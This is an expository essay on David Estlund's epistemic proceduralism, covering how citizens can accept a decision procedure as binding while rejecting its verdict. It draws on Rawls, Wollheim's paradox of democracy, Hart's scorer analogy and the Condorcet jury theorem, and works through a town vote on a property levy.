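# Accepting a decision procedure versus accepting each verdict it produces

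## Legitimacy, authority and the requirement that power be acceptable

A person can accept a decision procedure without accepting every decision it produces. Someone can support majority rule and still think the majority got last month's vote wrong. The distinction matters to a family of liberal theories, many of them indebted to the American philosopher John Rawls, which hold that a government may use power over people only if it can justify that power to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about almost every law, so these theories must specify what everyone has to be able to accept. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues in detail that the procedure for making laws must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, but each law need not be. A similar question arises if AI systems come to decide public matters, since people might accept such an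 arrangement and still reject particular results.

Suppose a town votes on a yearly levy on house values to pay for a new school. The council publishes the plan, holds open meetings for two months and then calls a vote, and the levy passes by 1,200 votes to 800. Many in the minority voted no on principle, because they think the levy will fall hard on homeowners with low incomes and that an income tax would have raised the same money more justly. They argued this at the meetings, and the majority listened and gave answers that the minority still finds poor. Suppose also that the minority is right, and the levy takes more from some households than justice allows, though it leaves everyone enough for a decent life. The case follows a first-person example in Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), about a tax that charges him too much after a proper democratic debate.

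The vote, along with the notice and meetings that led up to it, is the *procedure*, a way of reaching decisions that people fix before they know what the decisions will be. Majority vote and jury trial are the usual examples, though Estlund uses the word more broadly, for whatever causally explains an outcome. The levy is the *verdict*, the result the procedure produced in this case. Statutes, court judgments and officials' rulings are also verdicts.

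When the minority call the levy unjust, they judge it by a *procedure-independent standard*, one by which a verdict can be right or wrong however people reached it. Justice is such a standard, and so is actual guilt in a criminal trial. A law can therefore be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Estlund imagines a majority of well-informed citizens who ban bicycles from public roads. Their law may be fair in that a fair vote produced it, but unfair in that cyclists ought to be able to use the roads.

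Some theorists deny that there is a right answer for a vote to reach. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that there is no common good, and the founders of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, typically began from a similar denial. Estlund objects that this view implies people in politics are confused about what they are doing. Campaigners for civil rights laws want those laws because they think them just. If Schumpeter is right, their motive rests on a confusion, and so does the complaint of the town's minority. Estlund grants that they might really be confused, and he treats this implication as a reason to doubt the denial, not as a refutation.

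*Legitimacy*, in Estlund's sense, is the moral permissibility of enforcing a decision because of the process that produced it. *Authority* is the moral power to create a duty to comply by issuing a command. If the town may rightly use force against a household that refuses to pay, the levy is legitimate; if the vote gives the household a moral duty to pay, the town has authority. Authority can exist without legitimacy. Estlund describes a person who has recently received a lot of help from someone and would be wrong to refuse when the helper asks him to clean out a garage under the helper's direction. He has a duty to do as the helper asks, but the helper may not force him. The duty that authority creates can also be light enough for weightier duties to override it. Estlund limits the force that legitimacy concerns to violence and imprisonment, since a state that fines people will normally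 threaten one or the other if they do not pay.

### The qualified acceptability requirement

The 800 will want to know what could make it permissible to force them to pay an unjust charge. Part of Estlund's answer is the *qualified acceptability requirement*, which holds that power is legitimate only if some justification of it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view is *qualified* if its objections count against a justification of power, whether or not the point of view is true.

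The requirement is necessary but not sufficient, since enforcement that meets it might still be wrong for some other reason. A justification fails if a qualified outlook could reject one of its premises, even if nobody in the town has raised the objection. Where no justification succeeds, Estlund takes the default to be that there is no legitimate power, so the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to enforce. He applies the requirement to legitimacy, and only a weaker counterpart to authority.

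On a more radical view, any actual objection defeats a justification, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. Almost no law would then be legitimate, since somebody objects to nearly everything in politics. Estlund does not think the view absurd. If a person refuses sexual contact, the refusal settles the matter, however bad the reasons for it, and he sees no quick way to show that legal coercion is different. He therefore frames his own requirement to be compatible with the radical view, and says that he assumes the view is false without arguing against it. At this point he has not answered a resident who holds that nobody may tax her if she refuses, whether or not her refusal is qualified.

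The word "qualified" is there because some objections carry no moral weight. Estlund's example is a bigot who thinks black people or women have a lesser moral status and so opposes universal suffrage. If every possible outlook counted, this objection would defeat the case for universal suffrage, and no measure could pass, because for any measure one can imagine somebody, however deranged, who rejects it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has objected that every person counts, and that what the authorities do affects unreasonable people's lives as much as anyone's. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, replies that the unreasonable keep their vote and their freedom of speech. They lose only the power to defeat a justification, and Lister doubts that this is unequal treatment in any substantial sense.

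It is less obvious why a mistaken outlook should count. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, a short overview of the book, Estlund (2009) remarks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, the state would not be entitled to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The book explains this with an argument for compulsory Bible study in public schools: Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance; the state ought to use its force to have such truths taught in public schools; so it ought to use its force to have Christianity taught there. Non-Christians' disbelief does not make Christianity false. But even if Christianity is true, the conclusion depends on the claim that a doctrine's truth and importance are enough to permit coercion on its behalf. That claim is about how people may treat one another, and it could be false even if the doctrine is entirely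 true. Someone who cares only about truth therefore has to ask whether that claim is true as well.

Estlund has shown that the claim needs its own defence, and that its supporters cannot supply one merely by appealing to the value of truth. He does not say he has refuted it. His denial that knowing better entitles anyone to rule has the same basis. For the town, this means the majority could be right about the levy without that being enough to justify collecting it.

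So it matters a great deal which outlooks count as qualified. Estlund declines to draw a general line between qualified and disqualified outlooks, and judges particular ones as they come up. He rules out drawing the line in order to guarantee that some justification will pass. The majority cannot disqualify their opponents for opposing the levy.

The requirement also applies to itself, because it is one of the doctrines on which a justification of power relies. Every qualified outlook must therefore accept it, including its account of who is qualified. Each must include the view that all the qualified outlooks, and no others, can block a justification. Estlund calls this insularity. A rule that let only redheads block justifications would fail, since many redheads would reject it. Estlund secures insularity by counting an outlook as qualified only if it accepts the correct account of who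 is qualified.

Lister thinks that insularity has more serious drawbacks than this suggests. If outlooks lie along a line, and people recognise those whose outlooks are within a certain distance of their own, then people near the edge of the qualified range will recognise some who lie just outside it. For the set to close, they would have to reject the people closest to them and accept those at the opposite edge, which is an odd way to judge what is reasonable. Estlund's stipulation removes the difficulty by counting people as qualified only if they accept the standard, so their agreement is no independent check on it. The objection is serious for the foundations of the theory, but it makes little difference to the levy, since no plausible account of the qualified would leave out people who think that taxes should follow income.

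### From the constitution to the single law

Estlund's requirement generalises what Rawls called the liberal principle of legitimacy in *Political Liberalism* (1993). As Estlund quotes it, the principle holds that political power is "fully proper" only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials every citizen, regarded as free and equal, could reasonably endorse for reasons that people can recognise through the capacity for reasoning they share.

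On Rawls's wording, citizens must be able to endorse the essentials of the constitution, which include the equal civil and political liberties, but not each statute that a legislature enacts in accordance with them. A tax is likely to lie well outside the essentials. According to *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice*, a discussion of the book, Rawls explicitly denied that even his own principle of distributive justice was one of them. On the 1993 wording, then, the 800 could find the levy unjust and still have no complaint against its legitimacy, provided they could endorse the framework under which the town voted.

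Rawls's later statement, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), is less tidy. It ties legitimacy to a criterion of reciprocity, under which people who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens. The criterion "applies on two levels", to the constitutional structure and to the particular statutes enacted under it, so statutes also face a test, though a lenient one. Citizens may disagree about which conception of justice is the most reasonable while agreeing that all the contenders are reasonable, "even if barely so". When officials and citizens have reasoned in this spirit about constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, the law that the majority enacts is legitimate and binds even those who thought another law more reasonable.

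Some of the town's minority could accept that. They think a charge on income would be better, but they can see how a fair-minded neighbour might prefer a charge on houses. Others think the levy is plainly wrong, and it is not clear that they would, or should, concede that its terms are reasonable to accept.

Estlund's requirement is harder to satisfy because it applies to every premise in a justification, including factual statements and practical proposals as well as moral principles. To defend the levy on its merits, the majority must claim that the town needs the school, that the building will cost roughly what the council expects, that the value of a house is a fair measure of what its owner can pay, and that the gain to the children outweighs the hardship to poorer owners. A qualified outlook could reject any of these claims, and the 800 reject at least the one about house values. This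 defence therefore fails, even if every premise is true.

The same would happen to a planning rule or a change in sentencing policy. Lister asks why, if reasonable disagreement about the good life prevents the state from acting on a contested view of it, the reasonable objections of libertarians do not block redistributive policies. He considers ways of relaxing the requirement. One is to let people accept a policy for different reasons, but this does not help with a levy that some qualified people reject whatever reason is offered. Another, which he finds the most plausible, is to test only the basic grounds of a policy and exempt assessments of fact and judgments about how to weigh values. Estlund rules this out by insisting that every doctrine in the justification must pass the test. Lister concludes that so strict a demand severely limits what people may legitimately decide together.

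The default position makes the difficulty worse. If no justification for the levy survives, the town may not collect it, however large the majority, because a single possible objection from a qualified outlook has the same effect as 800 actual ones. Nearly every law has opponents of this kind, so almost no law is legitimate unless it can be justified by something other than its own merits, such as the procedure that produced it.

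## What it means to accept a procedure and disagree with its verdict

If the vote is to justify the levy, the 800 who opposed it must be able to accept the vote without changing their minds about the tax. "Accept" has two senses here. To *accept a verdict as correct* is to believe it is right. To *accept a verdict as binding* is to recognise that others may enforce it, or that one should comply with it, whatever one thinks of its merits. A tenant who loses a case against her landlord and pays what the court orders, while telling everyone that the judge misread the lease, accepts the judgment as binding but not as correct. Conversely, a driver can agree with a stranger that she has parked badly without thinking that the stranger may fine her.

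The town needs the minority to accept the levy as binding. In a passage that Nida-Rümelin quotes at the start of *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie*, Thomas Nagel describes a similar ideal in which each citizen can authorise the use of state power "not in direct detail" but by accepting the principles, institutions and procedures that determine its use.

### Wollheim's paradox

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in 1962, in *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy*, that this combination of attitudes looks incoherent. He pictured democracy as a machine. Citizens feed their choices into it, and it combines them and returns a single choice. Take one of the 800, who wants a charge on income (policy A) and not the levy on house values (policy B). González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition* (2017), sets the problem out in four steps, which for her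 come to this:

1. The town ought to enact A.
2. The town ought to enact whatever the majority chooses.
3. The majority has chosen B, and the town cannot enact both.
4. So the town ought to enact B.

She believes the first statement because she thinks A more just, and the second because she is a democrat. The third reports the vote, and the fourth follows from the second and third. She now seems to hold that the town ought to enact each of two policies when it can enact only one. Her beliefs contradict each other outright if there can never be two incompatible policies that the town ought to enact. González-Ricoy points out that the same difficulty would arise for someone who thought that the town should do whatever the pope, a panel of experts or a lottery decided. It is therefore not peculiar to democracy, although Wollheim, in a passage quoted in Will Jefferson's blog post *Is democracy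 really paradoxical?* (2006), located it "in the very heart of democracy".

One proposed solution is that she never wanted A outright, but only if most people did. Wollheim rejected this because she would say exactly the same of B, which leaves her with no opinion on the two policies. González-Ricoy adds that if everyone voted this way, each vote would depend on a forecast of all the others, and the result would be indeterminate. He gives the example of Mary, a diner who distrusts her own judgment and votes for whichever dish she expects her friends to pick. Her method works only if some of the friends know what they want. This solution also doesn't describe people who vote for a policy knowing that it will lose, or who keep campaigning for it afterwards.

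Another way out is to say that she goes along with B out of prudence, because resisting would do her more harm than good. Wollheim replied that some people accept a democratic result for moral reasons, and the puzzle remains for them. Donald Weiss offered a less self-interested version in 1973. As González-Ricoy reports it, she can believe that the town ought to enact A and that people ought to observe B, because keeping the law has good consequences. Those beliefs are consistent, but the paradox arose from a different belief, that the town ought to *enact* B. Brian Barry made a similar point against Weiss that year.

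Barry had his own reason to doubt that she could hold all four beliefs. In *Political Argument* (1965) he wrote that anyone whose principle makes no reference to other people's opinions is in effect setting herself up as a dictator. She may lack the power to get her way against everyone else, but she is saying that she would if she could. If so, a voter who is serious about the first belief has given up the second. González-Ricoy answers that someone can want A, have the power to impose it, and hold back because she thinks A should come about only by democratic means. He cites the protests against the coup that removed Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. A demonstrator in Cairo said the protests had nothing to do with Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood or Islam, and were about the polls and democracy. One man's statement doesn't show how common this attitude is, but Barry's claim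 fails if anyone can coherently hold it.

### Direct and oblique principles

Wollheim's own solution separates two kinds of moral principle. A *direct* principle picks out what it judges by a general description, such as murder, benevolence or telling lies. "Taxes should follow income" is direct. An *oblique* principle picks out what it judges by an artificial property that a person's will or an institution's action has given it. "The town should do what the majority votes for" is oblique, because a tax gets the property of being the majority's choice from the vote. Wollheim suggested that "A ought to be the case" and "B ought to be the case" are compatible when one rests on a direct principle and the other derives from an oblique one, even if A and B cannot both come about.

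He added the condition that the two principles must themselves be compatible. The voter meets it if she thinks that taxes should follow income and that the vote should settle what the town does. She would not meet it if she held that no town may ever tax house values, whoever votes for it, since that principle rules out one of the vote's possible results.

Schiller, in *On the Logic of Being a Democrat* (1969), found Wollheim's solution unsatisfactory. One obvious gap in it is that judgments that come from different principles can still conflict. For example, the duty to save a life may require a person to break the duty to tell the truth. González-Ricoy thinks that Wollheim noticed the right difference without explaining it. Truth-telling and life-saving both bear on a single question, what one ought to do, while the voter's two judgments answer separate questions. The first is which tax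 is right, and the second is what the town should do given that it needs a common decision. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) had already proposed that the voter answers two questions, with different factors to consider in each. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher whom González-Ricoy quotes, words the second question as what to do when people disagree over which policy is just.

On this account, the first belief is only that A is the right decision, and the fourth is that the town should carry out B. Jefferson reaches the same conclusion in a blog post by asking who is supposed to enact the policy. The voter thinks that A is the best policy, but because she is a democrat, she does not think the government should enact it regardless of the vote. She accepts that B is binding even though she thinks it is incorrect. González-Ricoy calls the two levels substantive and procedural legitimacy,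 whereas Estlund uses "legitimacy" only for the procedural level and treats the other as a judgment about justice.

The solution is harder to apply when the outvoted voter has to act. Suppose she is also the town clerk, whose job is to send out the bills. Her two beliefs are consistent, but she must either send the bills or not. If she is a democrat, she must give the vote real weight in that choice. Schiller argues that someone who conscientiously disobeys a valid democratic law is not necessarily acting against her democratic principles. He uses the notion of what is *prima facie* binding, meaning binding unless an overriding consideration tells against it. A clerk who believes that the vote binds her in this sense can refuse in an extreme case and still be a democrat, but she cannot refuse merely because she voted the other way.

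Sven Ove Hansson approaches the problem through preferences. His *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993) starts from Wollheim's description of a citizen who prefers A to B because he thinks A is the best policy. In *Social Choice with Procedural Preferences* (1996), Hansson observes that people who take part in a collective decision care about features of the procedure as well as the outcome. They may prefer consensus, being in the majority, or not having to compromise, so his formal framework has people rank patterns of votes. In the levy case, the options would then include how people voted, such as A with a majority behind it, B with a majority behind it, and A imposed against a majority. The voter can consistently rank them in that order. If the majority votes for B, her first choice is no longer available, and she prefers B to imposing A against the majority.

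Such a ranking shows that her attitudes are consistent, but she might hold it out of habit or a dislike of trouble. González-Ricoy likewise separates whether accepting the result is consistent from whether it is justified. A voter who rejected the second belief would face no paradox, and these solutions would not show that she was wrong.

### Practices, cases and final rulings

The two-question solution relies on a distinction that Rawls drew in 1955, in *Two Concepts of Rules*, between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action within it. If a child asks why a certain man went to jail yesterday, the answer is that he robbed a bank. If the child asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is that it protects the public. Rawls assigned the first question to the judge, who looks back to what the defendant did and what the law says, and the second to the legislator,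 who looks forward to the effects of having such a law. A judge who set aside the law whenever he thought a different sentence would do more good would be replacing the practice with another.

Rawls used baseball as a comparison. A batter who asks for a fourth strike will seem to be asking what the rules are. If he says he knows the rules but thinks four strikes would be best on this occasion, people will take it as a joke. He may argue in the off-season that the game should allow four strikes, but he cannot use that argument at the plate. Similarly, a resident who supports majority voting because it leads to good decisions over time is defending the practice. She cannot then treat a vote as void whenever its result is bad, because she would be supporting a different practice, in which votes count only when she agrees with them.

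The comparison is limited because a levy can be unjust whatever the vote. The rule about strikes is what makes a batter out, so it cannot be wrong about who is out. A closer parallel is with officials who apply a standard they did not make, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described such a case in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart imagined a game that people at first play without a scorer, applying the scoring rule themselves and sometimes disagreeing. They then appoint a scorer and agree that his rulings will be final. After that, a player's own statement of the score no longer settles anything, even when it is true and the scorer's is false. The scorer's job is to apply the same rule as before, as well as he can. "The score is whatever the scorer says it is" can mean that nobody can appeal, but it is wrong as an account of the scoring rule. If it were right, the players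 would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer could not make a mistake.

A ruling can therefore be *final* without being *infallible*. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, remarked in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. On Hart's account, being final does not make it infallible. Hart also saw that players can put up with occasional bad rulings and still be playing the original game. But if the mistakes become frequent, or the scorer stops trying to follow the rule, the players must at some point either stop accepting his rulings or admit that the game has changed. Their freedom to say that he got it wrong matters because without it nobody could tell when that point had come.

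In his later work, Hart also calls the kind of reason that a final ruling gives *content-independent*, meaning that it does not depend on what the decision tells people to do. Promises also give such reasons. Someone who promises to meet a friend at six has a reason to come at six, and if she had said seven, she would have had the same kind of reason to come at seven. If the vote gives the 800 a reason to pay the levy, it would have given the 1,200 the same kind of reason to do without it had they lost. Because the reason comes from the vote, showing that the levy is unjust does not cancel it, although the reason might not hold if a law were terrible enough.

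### Obeying without agreeing

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that voters who accept a properly conducted vote should also accept its verdict as correct. He held that the correct answer to a political question is whatever is common to the wills of all citizens, which he called the *general will*, and that a properly conducted vote discovers it. When the outvoted citizen finds that the contrary opinion has prevailed, "this proves merely that I was in error." Estlund notes that her only alternative is to conclude that the vote was improper because others were not addressing the question. In a well-ordered community she has no grounds for that conclusion, so she must give up her opinion as well as obey.

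Rousseau needs this because his is a *correctness theory*, on which a decision is legitimate only if it is correct. He also required one prior, unanimous agreement to be governed by majorities, which fits awkwardly with the idea that correctness alone makes a decision legitimate. On a correctness theory, anyone who thinks the levy unjust must think that the town may not enforce it. The 800 would have to deny its legitimacy unless someone persuaded them that they were wrong about the tax. Estlund therefore treats continuing disagreement among qualified people about which laws are correct as a conclusive objection to such theories.

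In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority, in that they recognise the outcome of a vote as establishing a binding rule, but do not submit their judgment to it. His doctoral dissertation, which Estlund quotes, had made the more general point that whatever authority people appeal to on questions of right and wrong, they can always ask how they know it will decide rightly. Estlund likewise holds that a proper vote gives a citizen moral reasons to comply, which are not reasons to believe that the result is right. If she has good grounds to think the majority mistaken, she ought rationally to believe that it is, but she ought morally, within limits, to obey the mistaken law. Estlund uses juries to approach the separate question of what could create such a duty.

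A defender of Rousseau might object that a sensible person would give up her opinion if the procedure was almost certain to be right. Estlund responds with a thought experiment. A person has a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement on which she has no strong opinion. She accepts, on some evidence, that 999 of the statements are true and one is false. She cuts the deck and finds the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible. Estlund thinks it is unclear whether she now has very good reason to accept it. She could consistently say that the card is almost certainly correct, that physician-assisted suicide still does not seem permissible to her, and that she is not prepared to share the judgment.

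Estlund contrasts this with physics. It may seem to a layman that two distant events can be simultaneous in an absolute sense, but if a physicist tells him they cannot, he should take her word for it. Moral questions seem to be different. Estlund challenges the assumption that anyone who accepts that a moral judgment is extremely probable has good reason to accept the judgment itself. Correctness theories need this assumption to explain why the minority should change its mind. Estlund says that it may be false and that, at the least, we cannot expect all reasonable citizens to accept it, which is a sufficient objection under the qualified acceptability requirement.

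Estlund admits that the case is puzzling. If the deck were perfectly reliable, the person would have to say that the statement is certainly true but that she does not believe it, and he concedes that this is probably not sensible to say. Still, the example shows that a person can know that a moral statement is very probably true and have no idea what makes it true. Such knowledge falls short of what people usually want from a moral conviction.

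The deck example helps the 800 much less. A voter who grants that the levy is 99.9 per cent likely to be just has conceded that her own opinion is almost certainly false, whether or not she calls this accepting the levy. She could still say that she does not see why the levy is just, but she could hardly say that it is unjust. The deck also involves only questions on which the person has no strong opinion, whereas the 800 have already argued for theirs. Estlund's main point does not depend on the deck, since a theory that requires only compliance does not need to change anyone's mind. If the 800 are entitled to go on thinking the levy unjust, the better explanation is that the vote is much less reliable than the deck.

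### Disagreeing with a procedure that is usually right

It takes only a little arithmetic to show that a person can think a procedure good and a particular verdict of it probably wrong. Suppose that on yes/no questions of some kind a citizen is right 90 per cent of the time and a procedure is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that neither answer is more likely beforehand, and that her errors are independent of the procedure's. Over 1,000 questions, the results should be about as follows:

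| | Procedure right | Procedure wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Citizen wrong** | 80 | 20 |

She and the procedure disagree on 260 of the 1,000 questions, and she is right on 180 of those. Learning that a verdict goes against her should therefore lower her confidence from 90 per cent to about 69 per cent, but she should still think the verdict is probably wrong. She also has no reason to revise her opinion of the procedure, since she expected it to make about 200 mistakes in 1,000 and has probably found one of them.

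When she and the procedure disagree, the odds that she is right are her usual odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by the procedure's (4 to 1). The result depends heavily on the assumption that she is right 90 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the odds become 7 to 12 and she should think the verdict is probably correct. There is no agreed record of past answers about the justice of taxes to check her against, and people tend to overrate themselves. Her neighbours have no particular reason to accept her estimate, so the example does not show that the town should follow her instead of the vote.

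Eighty per cent may also be far too low for a large vote. According to Condorcet's *jury theorem*, if voters judge a yes/no question independently and are on average more likely than not to be right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. In *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, Goodin (2002) infers from this that voters who treat one another's votes as evidence, and revise their opinions as probability theory requires, should find even relatively small majorities compelling, so opposition should vanish after a vote.

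If each of the town's 2,000 voters had only a 51 per cent chance of being right, then with a margin of 400 the odds that the majority was right would be about 9 million to 1. If one of the 800 in the minority were right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 51 per cent, the odds against her would still be about a million to 1. On these assumptions Rousseau would be right about what she should believe, and the 9-to-4 calculation would not apply to her.

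Goodin finds no way to avoid this result within the model and looks for an answer in parts of the political process outside it. His *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* (2003) considers several responses, including giving up this way of revising beliefs and treating disagreement itself as a sign of unreliability. The assumption of independence is an obvious weak point in the town's case, because the voters read the same plan and went to the same meetings. A misleading cost estimate could have led hundreds of them to the same mistake, and the votes would then be much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent judgments.

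Another difficulty remains even if the voters judge independently. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund use the theorem to infer the voters' reliability from the vote. If 60 per cent of voters support a proposal and 40 per cent oppose it, then under the theorem's assumptions the average voter's chance of being right is either 0.60 or 0.40. In the first case the majority is almost certainly right, and in the second it is almost certainly wrong. The levy passed by exactly that proportion, and the count cannot show which case holds. A resident has some reason to choose 0.40 if she thinks most of her neighbours are poor judges of this tax, perhaps because few of them know anyone with an expensive house and a small income. Being outvoted does not by itself give her such a reason.

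## Estlund's argument for testing the procedure and not each law

The majority cannot justify the levy on its merits, because a qualified outlook could reject some of the claims they would have to make. Estlund argues that they can justify it by the vote. He spreads the argument over several chapters of *Democratic Authority* and does not number his premises, but they come to this:

1. A state may enforce a law only if some justification for enforcing it contains no premise that a qualified point of view could reject.
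2. Most laws made under good conditions are legitimate.
3. For most laws, a qualified point of view could reject the claim that the law is correct.
4. So what justifies most laws is the procedure that produced them and not their correctness.
5. A procedure's fairness, or any other merit unconnected with the quality of its results, is too slight to justify force.
6. So the justification must appeal to the procedure's *epistemic value*, its tendency to reach verdicts that are right by a procedure-independent standard.
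7. All qualified points of view can accept that a proper democratic procedure does better than chance, and is the best, or close to it, among the procedures that anyone could defend to all of them.
8. Within limits, a state may enforce the verdicts of such a procedure even when they are mistaken.
9. So a state may enforce most democratically made laws, including many unjust ones.

Estlund calls this view *epistemic proceduralism*. The argument works by elimination, so it depends on the assumption that most laws are legitimate. Someone who doubts this can agree that neither correctness nor fairness justifies enforcement and conclude that nothing does. Estlund does not argue against this doubt here, because he treats the legitimacy of most laws as something for a theory of democracy to explain.

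Meeting the acceptability requirement is necessary for a law to be legitimate, but not sufficient. Estlund uses a comparison with juries to explain why a mistaken verdict could bind anyone.

### Two readings of the requirement

The move from the law to the procedure depends on what exactly every qualified point of view has to be able to accept. There are two ways to read the requirement:

- **Law by law:** for every qualified view *v*, *v* can accept the law.
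- **Estlund's reading:** there is a justification *J* for enforcing the law such that, for every qualified view *v*, *v* can accept every premise of *J*.

On Estlund's reading, all qualified people must accept the same justification. Suppose all the qualified people in a town accept a ban on hunting in the nearby woods, half because they think the woods are sacred and half because they think animals have rights, and each half rejects the other's reason. The ban passes the law-by-law test but fails Estlund's unless someone can find a justification that both halves accept. His reading can therefore be stricter than the other one, not just more lenient.

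The levy is the opposite case, which Estlund covers in a brief parenthesis in chapter 3. Just before it, he writes that a measure is illegitimate if it is open to qualified objections, which sounds like the law-by-law reading. He then restates this as the condition that a measure is illegitimate if no justification for it is beyond qualified objection. In the parenthesis, he adds that a law can be legitimate despite qualified objections, because it may also have a justification that is not open to them, "such as its source in a certain procedure".

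The town's majority could therefore leave the levy's merits aside and argue this way instead:

- The levy passed by 1,200 votes to 800 after two months of notice and open meetings.
- Votes held in this way reach just decisions more often than chance would, and no procedure that everyone could accept does clearly better.
- A town may enforce the result of such a vote unless the result is gravely unjust.
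- The levy is not gravely unjust.

A resident who thinks the levy takes too much from poorer owners can accept all four claims, because none of them implies that the levy is just. Her objection defeats the argument for the levy on its merits, but not the argument based on the procedure.

The last claim is still about the levy itself. A resident who thinks that any tax on a home is theft would reject that claim, and if her outlook is qualified, this justification fails too. Estlund offers no theory of where the limits lie, so his argument needs all qualified outlooks to agree that ordinary taxes fall within those limits. That is much easier to agree on than whether a particular tax is just, but it is still a substantive assumption.

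The wording of Estlund's formal principle raises a further worry, because it might seem to cover the levy after all. "No doctrine is admissible as a premise in any stage of political justification", he writes, unless all qualified people can accept it. His stages include the justification of single laws and administrative policies as well as constitutions, and his "doctrines" include practical proposals.

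The levy has to pass the test only in the sense that it needs a justification that passes. The principle restricts premises, and the levy's enforcement is the conclusion of the argument from the vote. The levy might become a premise later, when the council writes rules for billing. But justifying those rules requires only the premise that the town may collect the levy, not that the levy is just. If the argument from the vote is valid, anyone who accepts its premises is committed to the claim that the town may collect the levy.

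### Why neither correctness nor fairness is enough

Correctness theories fail the requirement because qualified people go on disagreeing about which laws are correct. Estlund thinks they may disagree about what justice is, and that even if they shared an account of justice that nobody qualified could reject, they would often disagree about which taxes satisfy it.

In his 1997 essay *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund considers a man who rejects the laws because he insists on being king, and another who rejects any law that the pope has not endorsed. He thinks a correctness theorist could dismiss such people however many there were. His objection to correctness theories is that much of the disagreement about laws is conscientious, and it does not depend on the number of dissenters alone.

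If the levy's correctness cannot justify it, perhaps the fairness of the vote can. *Fair proceduralism* is the view that democratic decisions are legitimate because everyone had an equal say in them. It does not depend on voters choosing well, so it can still hold if they are selfish or badly informed.

Estlund responds by asking why, in that case, the town should not flip a coin. It could choose the proposal in the usual way, then toss a coin instead of counting votes. This would be cheaper, and every resident would have the same chance of changing the result, which is zero. Yet hardly anyone would think a coin toss could justify forcing people to pay, at least not to the same extent as a vote. Estlund infers that something other than fairness justifies the vote, and suggests that we want the process to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be better than a coin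 toss.

Estlund supports this with an analysis of fairness. A procedure is *fully anonymous* if its result would be the same whatever the people involved were like. A coin toss is fully anonymous. Majority rule is only partly anonymous, because it ignores who cast each vote but responds to how people voted, which means it applies a non-procedural standard, roughly that outcomes should follow what more people favour. So anyone who defends a procedure as fair must either accept deciding by coin toss or appeal to something besides fairness.

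Estlund also explains why people turn to fair procedures at all. A group deciding whether to hike to the other side of an island would simply go if everyone knew the hike was a good idea. If they disagreed but all recognised an expert, they would ask the expert. If there were no expert, they might agree to send scouts and decide once the scouts reported. They would use a procedure whose sole merit was fairness only if they could not agree on any way of finding the right answer. Estlund thinks a democracy does not have to rely on fairness alone, because its members can agree that discussion and voting have some tendency to find just answers.

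An obvious reply is that a coin toss would be unfair to the town's majority. A coin is fair between two people with equal claims, but here 400 more people are on one side than the other. Estlund allows fair proceduralists to give this reply if they admit that it relies on a procedure-independent standard, though a very modest one. The debate is then about which standards are too controversial to use, and he sees no reason to prefer the most modest one available.

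This concession weakens the coin argument, since qualified people may find it easier to accept that numbers should count than that votes tend to be right. Estlund therefore needs a separate argument against the modest standard. He argues that counting suits cases where people merely want different things. If the question is which tax is just, the reason to collect people's moral judgments is that they bring some intelligence to the question, not that collecting them is fair to those who hold them. This is persuasive if the residents voted on what was just, but less so if most of them voted based on what they would pay themselves.

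Jeremy Waldron has defended majority decision as a way of respecting people, because it gives everyone's opinion a fair hearing. Estlund asks us to imagine that the participants' opinions are no better than random and that debate does not improve the results. Giving everyone an equal chance to persuade others would then be like settling policy by letting everyone throw darts at a board of options, because in both cases people get an equal chance to use a skill that some have much more of. Estlund thinks we prefer persuasion to darts because we expect people to be persuaded by good reasons. Waldron could reply that persuasion treats people as capable of reasoning in a way that throwing darts does not, but it would still be unclear why this respect justifies using force when the reasoning does not improve the decisions.

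In 1997 Estlund required a democratic procedure to be fair and to be the best of the better-than-random procedures that reasonable citizens could accept. The book drops the fairness condition and requires a procedure only to be close to the best. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, notes that the new wording requires less political equality.

The difference could matter. Suppose the town let only residents with surnames from A to M vote. They would probably decide about as well as the whole electorate, and the rule does not imply that they are wiser. It fails the 1997 test because it is unfair, but it might pass the later one. Estlund says his view keeps an element of fairness, because if no claim to superior wisdom is acceptable to all, the procedure should ignore who casts each vote. That excludes extra votes for the educated but not the alphabet rule. Peter reads him as considering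 only recognisably democratic procedures, which would exclude the rule, though that condition would need its own defence. Estlund could also say that a resident called Novak has a qualified objection to the rule, but her objection would be that it is unfair. Fairness would then be a reason for rejecting a procedure, even if it could not justify one.

### What everyone must accept about the vote

Under Estlund's acceptability requirement, all qualified points of view must be able to accept both the claim that the procedure has epistemic value and the conception of justice by which people judge that value.

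Estlund claims that democracy is epistemically better than random and the best, or close to it, among the procedures that could be defended to all qualified people. He does not claim that it is the most accurate procedure of all. A committee of three wise residents might decide more justly than the whole town, but qualified people would disagree about who is wise, so nobody could defend the committee to all of them.

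"Better than random" has to be measured in two ways, because a legislature can go wrong by passing unjust laws or by failing to pass laws that justice requires. One that never passed anything would avoid the first mistake and constantly make the second. Estlund therefore asks how likely a legislature is to pass a law that justice requires, and how likely a law it has passed is to be one that justice permits. On each measure, a procedure is random if its decisions have no connection with what justice requires or permits.

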